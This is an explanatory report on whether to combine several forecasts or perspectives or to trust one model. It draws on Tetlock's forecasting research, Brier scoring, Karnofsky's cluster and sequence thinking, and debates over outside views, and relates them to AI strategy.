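# Combining perspectives or trusting one: the evidence from forecasters and model ensembles, and its bearing on AI strategy

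## What it means to combine perspectives, and how predictions are scored

Combining perspectives means reaching one judgment from several sources of advice that disagree. A perspective is anything that yields a prediction or recommends an action, such as a formal model, a theory, an adviser or a rule of thumb. Weather services, epidemiologists and economists routinely combine models. Some people who think about AI strategy cite that practice as a reason to weigh many rough arguments about AI rather than follow a single explicit argument wherever it leads. Whether the practice supports their approach depends on what people combine and on what makes a prediction good.

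In spring 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send US Navy SEALs into a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, reports that the CIA's team leader was 95% certain that bin Laden was there, that most others put the chance at about 80%, and that some went as low as 40%. A simplified version has three advisers, at 95%, 80% and 40%, and a president who will approve the raid only if the chance is at least 75%. If the president relies on the team leader as the adviser who knows the evidence best, the raid goes ahead. If the president averages the numbers, the result is about 72% and the raid is off. If the president counts votes, two of the three advisers are above the threshold and the raid goes ahead. With a threshold of 60%, the average and the vote would agree, so the method matters when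 the decision is close. A vote also ignores how confident each adviser was, since 76% and 99% count the same.

Obama in fact called it a coin flip. In KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman objects that this implicitly gave most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. The arithmetic supports him, because even if the 95% estimate is ignored, the 40% estimate needs three quarters of the remaining weight to bring the result down to 50%. Averaging also doesn't correct for estimates that advisers have deliberately adjusted. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, gave 60% and told Obama that this was deliberately a bit low, because he remembered how the agency had misjudged Iraq's weapons.

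Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a decision-maker can always condense a range of probabilities into one number without losing anything that standard intelligence reports contain. They treat statements of confidence separately, and find them most useful when they indicate how much that number might change with new information. For example, two advisers might both estimate 60%, one after months of study and the other after a glance at the file, but only the second should expect their estimate to change much by next week.

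### Foxes and hedgehogs, clusters and sequences

People who lean towards many perspectives are usually called foxes, and those who lean towards one are called hedgehogs. The labels come from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." The philosopher Isaiah Berlin used it to sort writers and thinkers in *The Hedgehog and the Fox*, a 1953 essay on Tolstoy's view of history. Hedgehogs relate everything to a single central vision (Berlin's examples include Plato, Dante and Dostoevsky), while foxes pursue many ends that may be unrelated or even contradictory (Aristotle, Shakespeare, Pushkin). Tolstoy, in Berlin's account, was a fox by nature who believed in being a hedgehog. Berlin warned that the scheme becomes absurd if pressed. He also noted that the original line may mean only that the fox, for all its cunning, loses to the hedgehog's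 one defence, which would make it a proverb in favour of hedgehogs.

In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" for experts who forecast political events, and he placed people on the spectrum between them by their answers to a questionnaire. Mellers, Stone and colleagues write in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that a hedgehog prefers parsimonious explanations of politics and a fox prefers an eclectic blend of causes. Tetlock found the foxes less prone to overconfidence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes a description in which Tetlock says that hedgehogs stretch their one idea into new domains and get impatient with people who do not see it, while foxes stitch together diverse sources and doubt their own skill at forecasting. The labels therefore cover temperament as well as method. A fox uses many perspectives and is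 also modest about the result, though someone could in principle do one without the other.

A second pair of terms describes ways of making a decision, regardless of who makes it. The terms come from *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a 2014 GiveWell essay by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator. Sequence thinking relies on one explicit chain of reasoning or model. The decision-maker breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts what the guesses jointly imply. One large enough number can determine the decision, even if it is the least certain number in the chain.

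Cluster thinking means making a decision by looking at it from several perspectives and weighing their conclusions against each other. A very uncertain perspective gets limited influence, however extreme its conclusion.

The essay's example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that funds basic research towards colonizing space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then reduces the estimates to account for doubt. They cut the vaccination estimate by 50% twice, which leaves a quarter of it. They cut the space estimate by 95% for speculative inputs, then by 75% for doubts about the organization, by 80% because experts prefer the vaccination charity, and by 95% because charities of that kind have a better track record. This leaves one part in 8,000, but the space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher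 than the vaccination charity's. An estimate that counts everyone who might ever live in space can easily be that high.

A cluster thinker starts with the same facts and calculation but treats the result as one uncertain point in favour of the space charity. The better organization, the expert opinion and the track record all favour the vaccination charity, and each deserves a fair amount of confidence, so the cluster thinker chooses that charity. The cluster thinker has not concluded that space colonization is unlikely or unimportant, only that the calculation may not count for much while it rests on so many guesses. On this approach, a speculative argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an equally speculative argument that it is ten times as promising.

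A perspective gets more weight if it is more robust, which GiveWell describes roughly as the odds that its conclusion would survive more information and more thought. Robustness is close to the confidence that Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report next to their probabilities. If an expected-value calculation is robust enough, both styles lead to the conclusion it supports.

### Ensembles, members and baselines

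An ensemble is a set of models or forecasters, called members, whose outputs are combined into one. Suppose three weather models predict tomorrow's high as 18, 20 and 25 degrees. With equal weighting, which means taking a simple average, the ensemble predicts 21.

The usual measure of how far off a numerical prediction was is squared error, the difference between the prediction and the outcome multiplied by itself. If the high turns out to be 20, the members' squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, and the ensemble's is 1. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so a miss of five degrees counts 25 times as much as a miss of one. In this case the ensemble did better than two of its members and worse than the third, because the errors above and below 20 partly cancelled.

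A baseline is a simple rule used for comparison. "Tomorrow will be like today" is a baseline, and if today's high was 17 and tomorrow's differs by 3 degrees, its squared error is 9. A model that can't beat the baseline has added nothing, however sophisticated it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, about a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, compares the participants with two baselines: no change, and a continuation of the current trend.

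Averaging an ensemble is not quite the same as cluster thinking. The difference is easy to miss with probabilities, because none can exceed 100%, which limits how far one member can move the average. When estimates have no upper limit, a single extreme one can dominate the average. If three analysts estimate that one programme does 2, 3 and 100,000 times as much good as another, the simple average is about 33,000, while the median, the middle value, is 3. A cluster thinker would want something closer to the median, or a cap on the third analyst's influence. Evidence that averages predict well is therefore not automatically evidence for cluster thinking.

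### Scoring a probability

The standard measure for a forecast such as "75% likely" is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It applies squared error to probabilities. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

There are two versions. The one-outcome version looks only at the event itself. If the forecast was 75% and the event happened, the score is

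(1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625.

The two-outcome version, which is Brier's original, also scores the 25% that the forecaster gave to the event not happening, and adds the two:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

The first runs from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, the second is always double the first, so both rank forecasters in the same order. But the same number means different things on the two scales. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

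This report refers most often to the tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it, and the project's superforecasters were originally the top 2% of its volunteers. The tournament scored forecasts on the 0-to-2 scale, and the 0.125 example above comes from Mellers and colleagues. Because forecasters could update every day, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes averaging scores first over the days a question was open and then over questions, so a question open for months counted no more than one that closed within a week. According to AI Impacts, giving every option equal probability would have scored 0.53 on one year's questions, slightly above 0.5 because some questions had more than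 two possible answers.

Not all papers on the same project use this scale. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) analyses the project's superforecasters with scores between 0 and 1. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests how well language models forecast, also uses scores between 0 and 1. Readers have to double its scores to compare them with those of the IARPA tournament, and the questions also differ in difficulty, which limits the comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament reports accuracy in standard deviations from the median participant, which does not convert into either scale.

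Squaring the distance gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. On the one-outcome scale, a forecaster who believes 75% has an expected score of about 0.19 if they report 75%, which is better than the 0.25 they would expect from reporting 100%. If the score were the plain distance, reporting 75% would give an expected score of 0.375 and reporting 100% would still give 0.25, so forecasters who wanted the best score would exaggerate.

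Judging a forecaster's skill takes many questions, because luck can decide the score on any one of them. Bin Laden was in the compound, so on the 0-to-2 scale the adviser who said 95% scores 0.005, the one who said 80% scores 0.08 and the one who said 40% scores 0.72. Had the compound been empty, their scores would have been about 1.8, 1.28 and 0.32, reversing the ranking.

A score over many questions can also be split into parts, including calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, it should rain on about 80% of the days when a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who gives a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains every other day has perfect calibration but no discrimination,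 so their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

Merkle and Hartman set out the standard formula, in which the Brier score equals uncertainty, plus miscalibration, minus discrimination. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency of the event, so it measures how hard the questions are and not how good the forecaster is. Here are three invented forecasters over ten days, five of them wet, on the one-outcome scale:

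| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% on five days (four wet), 20% on five days (one wet) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 60% on every wet day, 40% on every dry day | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The last two forecasters have the same score for different reasons. The one who uses 80% and 20% is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on 80% of the days given 80% and 20% of the days given 20%, but two days are on the wrong side of 50%. The one who uses 60% and 40% discriminates perfectly between wet and dry days, but the probabilities are far too close to 50%. A user who knew this could correct the second forecaster by moving the probabilities towards 0% and 100%, but no such adjustment would fix the first forecaster's two misplaced days. Tetlock's 2005 study reports calibration and discrimination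 separately, and a claim that one group "forecast better" can refer to either.

### Three positions

The first position is that when several perspectives bear on a question and nobody can show that one of them is right, a sensible person should by default use them all and keep any uncertain one from dominating. A GiveWell essay defends this approach, which it calls cluster thinking, for choosing among a given set of actions, partly by arguing that successful prediction systems work in a similar way. The essay prefers sequence thinking for generating ideas and for discussion. It concedes that cluster thinkers are frustrating to argue with, because they may give an argument little weight even when they find no flaw in it. To change their minds, one has to make the argument less uncertain.

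Others would rely on the best single model. If one adviser understands the problem and two do not, the president should listen to the one who does, because averaging in the other two makes the answer worse. Critics can also find and fix a faulty assumption in an explicit model, but a judgment that weighs many impressions contains nothing definite to fix. And if one consideration is thousands of times as important as the rest, a method that caps its influence will get the answer wrong. Expert opinion and track records can still be inputs to the model, as they were in the space charity's discounts, but the model determines how much they matter.

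People who hold the third position accept combination for repeated, scored predictions but deny that its success there carries over to one-off choices. IARPA asked hundreds of questions with clear answers, mostly about events between a month and a year away. AI Impacts grants that such results do not directly show how predictable advanced AI is, but regards the forecasters' habits as general enough to imitate anyway. People who hold the third position are less willing to take that step. A government deciding whether to back a pause in AI development will not face that choice a hundred times and learn from its average score. Its advisers will also disagree partly about what matters, which cannot be scored against any outcome. For example, Obama's advisers could have agreed on a probability of 72% and still disagreed about how many soldiers' lives to risk on it.

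## The case for combining perspectives

Holden Karnofsky gives several reasons for preferring cluster thinking, and the easiest to test is that it resembles prediction methods that work in practice. In the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky writes that successful prediction systems in finance, software and political forecasting generally combine several models and are designed to keep any one model from dominating when it contradicts the others. If one model gave an answer ten billion times larger than the rest, the system's builders would suspect a coding error.

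The essay supports this with a passage from *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), in which the election forecaster Nate Silver writes that group forecasts tend to be more accurate than individual ones. Tetlock told Silver that foxes are often able to "do inside their heads what you'd do with a whole group of hedgehogs". Silver takes this to mean that foxes question themselves instead of a group of experts, and combine different kinds of information as a varied group would. Karnofsky's quotation has an ellipsis where Silver gives the size of the advantage, often 15 to 20 percent depending on the discipline, and adds that the group forecasts aren't necessarily good. The full passage therefore supports a moderate improvement.

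### Many outside views and many weak arguments

Karnofsky credits two earlier posts with similar ideas. Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) starts from the difference between inside and outside views. Someone who plans a project step by step and concludes that it will take six weeks is using an inside view, while someone who ignores the steps and notes that similar projects took three months is using an outside view. On unfamiliar questions, people disagree about which cases are similar, and each can insist on their own comparison. Muehlhauser proposes using many outside views, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result with an inside view if there is good reason to.

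The post uses the example of choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews, a friend's opinion and the diner's usual liking for Asian food favour a Thai place. Then someone gives the diner a fruit containing miraculin, a molecule that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, and the diner predicts that the meal will disappoint. When Muehlhauser asked how cluster thinking would handle this, Karnofsky answered that knowledge of the fruit's effect could count as a separate perspective, held confidently enough to outweigh the others. Both therefore let a single piece of knowledge decide the question if it is robust enough.

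The other post, *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument* (Sinick, 2013), is by Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had worked at GiveWell. Sinick recalls looking for one argument strong enough to settle each important question, such as whether donors should fund work on AI risk, but the conclusions kept changing as new evidence came in. Some other people's views held up better, and Sinick eventually noticed that these people relied on many largely independent arguments that each looked weak.

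Sinick's worked example is the claim that majoring in a quantitative subject raises a student's expected earnings, on average. There are six arguments for it, and each has an obvious objection:

| Argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| Graduates in these subjects earn more | They may have had more ability or better connections to begin with |
| Finance and software jobs pay well and need quantitative skills | High-school mathematics may be enough for them |
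| The degree signals intelligence to employers | Students can signal it in other ways, and harder courses may lower their grades |
| Quantitative work gives practice in testing beliefs | Earnings may depend more on social connections |
| Most people believe the claim | They probably believe it because of the correlation in the first row |
| Sinick's contrarian friends have never disputed it | They only get round to disputing a few popular beliefs |

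None of these six arguments would convince a sceptic alone, but to dismiss them all, a sceptic needs the objection to each one to succeed. If each objection has a 50% chance of succeeding and they are independent, the chance that all six succeed is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Sinick acknowledges that they are not fully independent and settles on roughly 90% confidence in the claim.

The calculation makes the method look more reliable than it is. It gives the chance that every argument fails, but the claim could be false even if one weak argument holds. The arguments also overlap. If popular belief and the friends' silence are both based on the same earnings figures, only four independent arguments remain, and the chance that they all fail rises to about 6%. Sinick suspects that hidden dependence like this is the main way the method goes wrong. For example, a venture capitalist might like a startup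 because its sector is growing, colleagues approve of it, the project looks good and impressive people are joining, but a bubble could be causing all four. Sinick advises using many weak arguments while also searching for one strong argument.

### The four premises

To get from the record of forecasters and ensembles to advice about a decision, the case needs four premises:

1. A combination beats its typical member.
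2. Nobody can reliably pick the best member in advance.
3. One thinker can imitate a crowd.
4. The gains hold for the decision at hand.

A lot of evidence shows that combinations are more accurate than their typical member. *Combining forecasts* (2014), a paper on predicting elections, cites a 2001 review of thirty studies by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong. Across those studies, the average of the forecasts had 12% less error than the typical individual forecast. An improvement of that size would reduce a 5-point miss on a candidate's vote share to 4.4 points. The combined forecasts were often more accurate than even the best forecast that went into them. According to the paper, combining helps because each method and data set has its own bias, and these biases tend to cancel.

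A combined forecast that beats the typical member is of little use if someone knows which member is best. Muehlhauser gives an example that seems to favour picking one perspective. The speed at which a chip carries out one instruction after another had risen for decades, so an outside view implied that it would keep rising. An inside view based on energy use and heat indicated that the rise would stop around 2005, and it stopped in 2004. When a reader asked whether this was hindsight, a researcher working for Muehlhauser checked the semiconductor industry's roadmaps. They had identified the obstacles well in advance and dated them accurately. But the editions from 2001 to 2005 also projected chip speeds that turned out to be far too high, although they described these figures as targets. The researcher found warnings that progress might stop, but no predictions that it would. A software developer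 in the same discussion remembered the limit as obvious, so the case is disputed. It at least suggests that people can have the right model without relying on it.

The comparison between a thinker and a crowd is more doubtful. People in a crowd have read different things and make different mistakes, but one person imagining six points of view brings the same memory and blind spots to each. Michael Miller, a reader of the GiveWell essay, objected that a cluster thinker has only beliefs about other perspectives, and that these may be wrong. Tetlock is more optimistic. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the 2005 book, Collins reports Tetlock's suggestion that foxes weigh conflicting considerations in something like a flexible weighted average. Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* quotes Tetlock and Dan Gardner's summary of how foxes work: "In a word, they aggregate."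 Both accounts describe how foxes think, but only scored forecasts can show whether thinking this way makes them more accurate.

For anyone choosing a strategy, it matters a lot whether the gains carry over to their decision, and the essay has little evidence on this. Karnofsky emphasizes that cluster thinking should lead to better decisions, and that cluster thinkers often decide without settling their other beliefs. But forecasting studies score stated beliefs, so anyone who cites them in support of cluster thinking has to assume that a method that improves stated probabilities also improves decisions made without stating any.

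Some of Karnofsky's other arguments avoid this problem because they don't rely on forecasting, including one about long chains of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson lists ten propositions that together support signing up for cryonics (having one's body frozen in the hope of later revival), and gives each a probability between 50% and 80%. If each is 65% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten hold is about 1.3%. If one of those probabilities should be 1 in 100,000, that result is 65,000 times too high. Leaving out a necessary condition also makes the result too high. Karnofsky therefore expects such errors mostly to make unusual plans look better than they are.

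Karnofsky also asks what a drunk person should do on finding a persuasive argument for jumping from a height. The person could give the argument less weight because they are drunk, but their impaired mind would be choosing how much less. A fixed limit on how much an uncertain argument can count avoids that weakness. The example is persuasive for people who know they are impaired. It is less clear how far it applies to a sober analyst who has checked the argument with others, and Karnofsky agrees that the analogy weakens as a person becomes more rational relative to other people.

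### Capping extreme estimates

Averaging alone doesn't limit how much one estimate can change the result. Suppose ten analysts estimate how much good a new programme would do, as a multiple of what the current one does. Nine say 1 and the tenth says 10,000. The mean is 1,000.9 and the median is 1. A funder who would switch programmes for anything above 2 would switch if they used the mean but not if they used the median. If the tenth analyst now says a million, the mean rises to 100,000.9 and the median doesn't change. The funder could also cap every estimate at 10 before averaging. The mean would then be 1.9 whether the tenth analyst said 10,000 or a million, so the analyst would still have some influence but couldn't gain more by giving a bigger number.

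The statistician Francis Galton similarly objected in 1907 that averaging gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness", according to the chapter *Statistical Investigations* in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. The biography mentions a jury assessing damages as one case where he thought the average misleading. Most of the group would consider any figure other than the median either too high or too low. But the biography notes that the median usually has a larger error than the mean when the data are carefully recorded observations. Capping extreme values helps if they are mostly mistakes but otherwise wastes information.

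Collins reports that removing outliers makes group averages of forecasts even more accurate, which is some evidence for capping. It is weaker evidence for capping arguments about which cause or strategy matters most, because removing a few stray forecasts is a much smaller step than limiting an argument whose conclusion, if correct, would be thousands of times as important as everything else.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tries to derive the limit from uncertainty. Each perspective gives an estimate *e* of how good an action would be. Each estimate also has an uncertainty *u*, the standard deviation of where it might end up if the thinker knew more and reasoned better. If the uncertainties follow bell curves and are uncorrelated, the combined estimate is

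(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) / (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …).

An estimate that is ten times as uncertain gets a hundredth of the weight. If the uncertainty *u* stays fixed, a larger estimate *e* still moves the total in proportion, so the weighting doesn't strictly cap an estimate's influence. Extreme claims lose their influence only if their uncertainty grows with their size.

Karnofsky's *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014) applies the idea to Alice, whose friend wants $1,000 for a startup. Alice calculates that her stake will be worth $20,000 in five years, based on a 1 in 10,000 chance that the company will be worth $20 billion, but she admits that the right figure could easily be $20 or $20 million. Estimates based on the returns of similar investors and the opinions of two friends are $1,454 and $500, respectively. The simple average of the three estimates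 is about $7,300. The example instead combines full, long-tailed probability distributions, and the median of the result is $960, so Alice would roughly get her money back.

If Alice's own calculation gave 10⁵⁰ dollars and was correspondingly less certain, the combined median would be $896, slightly lower than before. If she kept a more ordinary estimate but was 80% sure that its corrected value was at least $10,000, the median would be $6,569, almost seven times the original result. However, an investor who cares about average returns needs the mean, not the median. Karnofsky added a note saying that the long-tailed distributions produce unrealistically high means, but that the qualitative conclusions apply to means as well.

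Nick Beckstead, another former GiveWell employee, found a problem with the formula. Suppose one perspective gives 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and another gives 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The formula returns about 1,089, even though the second perspective almost rules out any value that low. Both estimates are uncertain by 1%, but the formula uses absolute uncertainty, so it gives more weight to the smaller one. Measuring uncertainty in proportion to the estimate would fix this case.

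Robert Wiblin, also in a comment on the GiveWell essay, raised an objection that applies to capping in general. Suppose a charity that promotes space colonization already gets top marks for potential impact and still loses to a rival. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. Under a cap, the charity still loses by about the same margin. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking fails less often but fails in the cases that matter most, which would improve the median outcome and might lower the average one. Karnofsky replied that the discovery might well make just as little difference to an ideal reasoner, and that uncapped reasoning leads to conclusions that are clearly irrational, not just usually wrong, as with the drunk person. Neither offered data, and forecasting tournaments are unlikely to settle the question because they rarely, if ever, include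 questions on which one consideration is billions of times as important as the others.

Karnofsky recommends cluster thinking only for making the final choice. Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for generating ideas and considers it scarcer than cluster thinking. Karnofsky also admits to having underestimated several explicit arguments, including those about global catastrophic risks and the gains from labour mobility, because they looked like naive chains of logic. Their proponents turned out to have researched them more thoroughly than Karnofsky had realized.

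Karnofsky also denies that people should treat a shaky probability estimate as a low one, or that donors should avoid long shots. He considers reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause and describes GiveWell itself as a speculative long shot. When GiveWell started, he thought that many of its ideas were probably wrong, but acted on them anyway so that they could be tested and improved.

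## The case for relying on one good model

Suppose an event looks 50% likely before anyone investigates, and then two advisers each report 80%. If both read the same file, the second report adds nothing and 80% is the right answer. If they found separate evidence, and each piece alone would justify 80%, the two together justify about 94%. Each piece multiplies the odds by four, raising them from 1:1 to 16:1. Averaging gives 80% in both cases because it uses only the advisers' conclusions and ignores whether their evidence overlaps.

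A single larger model containing all the evidence would get both cases right, and combining conclusions at best approximates that model. Karnofsky accepts this much in his GiveWell essay, where he treats both cluster and sequence thinking as manageable substitutes for an ideal way of combining beliefs, although he considers cluster thinking closer to the ideal in some respects. Someone who favours one model would answer that a careful reasoner should build as much of the ideal as possible by finding out what each adviser knows and adding it to the model.

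The Good Judgment Project made a rough correction of this kind when it pushed its combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%, by an amount that depended on how diverse and sophisticated the forecasters were (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). One expert told Kokotajlo that more recent data made the success of this step look like a fluke. A larger model also needs information that people often lack. Someone who wrongly assumes that the two advisers have separate evidence will say 94% when the evidence supports only 80%.

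The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita combines facts from experts in a single game-theory model, which then produces a forecast. In a response to Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), an essay on the poor record of expert forecasts, he says he asks experts only for facts about the people who want to influence a decision: what outcome each wants, how much each cares, how flexible each is and how much power each has. He writes that the CIA and others credit such methods with about 90% accuracy. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock ask whether the model beats the average forecast of the same experts. Beating 80% of the experts individually would not be enough, since their average often does that too.

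### Diluting a good analysis

Averaging can also make a good forecast worse. Suppose a good weather model predicts a high of 21 degrees, two poor ones predict 26 and 28, and the high turns out to be 20. The good model's squared error is 1. The average is 25, so its squared error is 25. The errors didn't cancel because all three models predicted too high a temperature.

In Tetlock's 2005 study of expert forecasters, one method did far better than the rest. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Tetlock's finding that the best human forecasters struggled to predict more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while a family of statistical models explained 47% on average. An analyst with access to those models would have had little reason to give the experts equal weight. But the models mostly projected past data forward and had no deep theory of politics, and the experts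 who relied on one big theory did worse than random guessing. The result therefore supports using a good model, but not trusting the person with the most elegant explanation.

The same study found that extra perspectives can make the people most open to them less accurate. Tetlock had experts work through several alternative scenarios, an exercise meant to broaden their thinking. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and their accuracy didn't change. Foxes took the scenarios seriously and became less accurate. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book of the same name, LeCompte explains that imagining a scenario in detail makes it seem more likely, so the probabilities of rival scenarios can add up to well over 100%. A single model that divides 100% among the possibilities rules out that mistake. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited.

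### Unfamiliar conditions

A pattern in past data helps little when conditions change enough to break it. In the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky grants that sequence thinking often seems necessary for understanding an issue deeply, which he says includes making good predictions in "radically unfamiliar contexts." In his experience, people who rely on sequence thinking ask naive questions about a new subject but eventually understand it better than cluster thinkers, who often have reasonable views from the start but improve less with study.

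In another response to Gardner and Tetlock, the economist John Cochrane argues that conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a certain action, require an understanding of causes. Cochrane concedes that big structural models of the economy are no better than simple correlations at unconditional forecasts, which predict what will happen without assuming any such action. For example, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates helps predict a recession, but a government could not prevent the recession by changing the gap. Cochrane's example of a successful conditional forecast is Milton Friedman's argument in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down and would lead to stagflation (high inflation and high unemployment together). Friedman reached this conclusion from a few principles, and Cochrane thinks that economists who mixed in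 sociology, psychology and Marxism would have ended up "hopelessly muddled".

Friedman's success is one example that Cochrane selected after the event. Bueno de Mesquita offers another, a May 2010 warning to investors that Hosni Mubarak's government in Egypt faced replacement in the coming year. Mubarak fell in February 2011, and *The Economist*'s published forecast for that year contained no hint of the Arab uprisings. Neither case shows how reliable the method is without a count of the warnings that proved wrong.

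Gardner and Tetlock doubt that conditional questions would have improved the hedgehogs' results. In their Cato Unbound reply, they point out that experts are no better at predicting policy changes than at predicting economic or military events, and that people misjudge combinations of events. For example, people may think mass drowning in California caused by a dam collapse is more likely than mass drowning there from any cause. Neither point quite answers Cochrane, whose claim is about what follows once a government has adopted a policy, not how likely the government is to adopt it or how likely the policy and its predicted result are to occur together. Gardner and Tetlock's practical objection is stronger. When a conditional forecast fails, the forecaster can say that the government didn't adopt quite the right policy. Hanson suggests scoring only the forecasts whose conditions came true.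 That would work, but it would require many more forecasts than Tetlock's study, which was already a huge effort.

For anyone choosing a strategy, this is probably the most important argument on this side, because a choice between actions depends on conditional forecasts.

Foxes also need someone to build the models they combine. According to Kokotajlo, Tetlock accepts that hedgehogs do the deep thinking that produces detailed causal models and interesting questions, which superforecasters then evaluate and combine. The superforecaster Bill Flack agrees. If everyone only weighed other people's conclusions, they would soon run out of new ones. Societies and research teams therefore have a good reason to support hedgehogs, but a decision-maker who has several hedgehogs' models still has to decide whether to trust one or combine them.

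### Bold forecasts and rare events

Hedgehogs attribute their poor scores to making bold forecasts, which often fail but sometimes identify a dramatic change that cautious forecasters miss. Gardner and Tetlock, writing in Cato Unbound, find this defence more plausible than Cochrane's. They say that hedgehogs account for a disproportionate share of the spectacular successes but also raise many false alarms, and that whether the successes justify the false alarms is a value judgment.

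In an invented example, five of 100 countries will collapse within a year. A bold forecaster warns about 30 countries and catches four of the collapses, which leaves 26 false alarms and one miss. A cautious forecaster warns about three and catches one, which leaves two false alarms and four misses. If all errors are equally bad, the cautious forecaster is far better, with six errors against 27. If a miss is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm, the bold forecaster is better.

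But a government doesn't necessarily need bold forecasters to avoid serious misses. It can prepare for a collapse when the forecast probability reaches 10% instead of waiting for 50%. This works if cautious forecasters give endangered countries higher probabilities than safe ones, even when all their probabilities are low.

In the book's sixth chapter, Tetlock adjusted the scores to take account of the hedgehogs' objections. LeCompte summarizes the results:

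| Objection | Result of the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Correct bold forecasts deserve extra credit | No reasonable bonus made up for the bold forecasts that failed |
| Some questions were harder than others | Both groups gained, so hedgehogs did not catch up |
| The scorers got some outcomes wrong | Both groups disputed outcomes about equally often, so hedgehogs did not catch up |
| Near misses deserve partial credit | Hedgehogs closed some of the gap, but only implausibly large credits closed all of it |

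LeCompte doesn't say what percentage of the gap closed. Some forecasters also argued that they had made "the right mistake", since it is better to be safe than sorry. Collins reports that Tetlock's adjustments for this argument also failed to close the gap, and that the experts who excused their own near misses almost never excused those of people who had made different predictions.

These results weaken the hedgehogs' defence but don't refute it. An adjustment that looks implausibly large for ordinary political questions might be reasonable if one miss would be a catastrophe. But anyone who argues this has to say how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm, and accept the false alarms that result.

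### The outside view

An obvious way to check a causal model is to take the outside view, which means looking at how similar cases turned out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, accepts that this works for everyday plans. His *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only estimated a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In a similar study, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did.

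Yudkowsky compares such cases to drawing another ball from the same barrel. A student's next essay resembles the earlier ones as much as they resemble each other. Nobody has a barrel of earlier self-improving AIs, so people choose different comparisons:

- A commenter on the blog LessWrong compared the expectation of such an AI with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly all been false.
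- Hanson compared it with earlier jumps in growth. The number of farmers doubled about every 860 years and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15, so Hanson projected that the next economy would double every week or two.
- Yudkowsky would compare it with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, after which nothing went on as before.

Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" and would rather reason about causes, even if that yields only weak and vague predictions. In the comments, Hanson denied having tried to end the discussion with one projection, and said the two views differ in degree. Inside views use more abstract concepts and longer chains of inference than outside views, which use familiar surface features. He asked Yudkowsky to examine how well concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had worked for others who relied on them.

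Experiments on shopping and homework don't show which comparison to use for AI. But the lack of a good comparison doesn't make a causal theory accurate, and vague predictions are hard to score.

Kokotajlo changed position on the outside view. The 2019 review recommended using it far more than people naturally would. When forecasters in the Good Judgment Project labelled the methods behind their forecasts, only the use of comparison classes was significantly linked to higher accuracy. Kokotajlo noted that this might partly be because questions with a good comparison class are easier.

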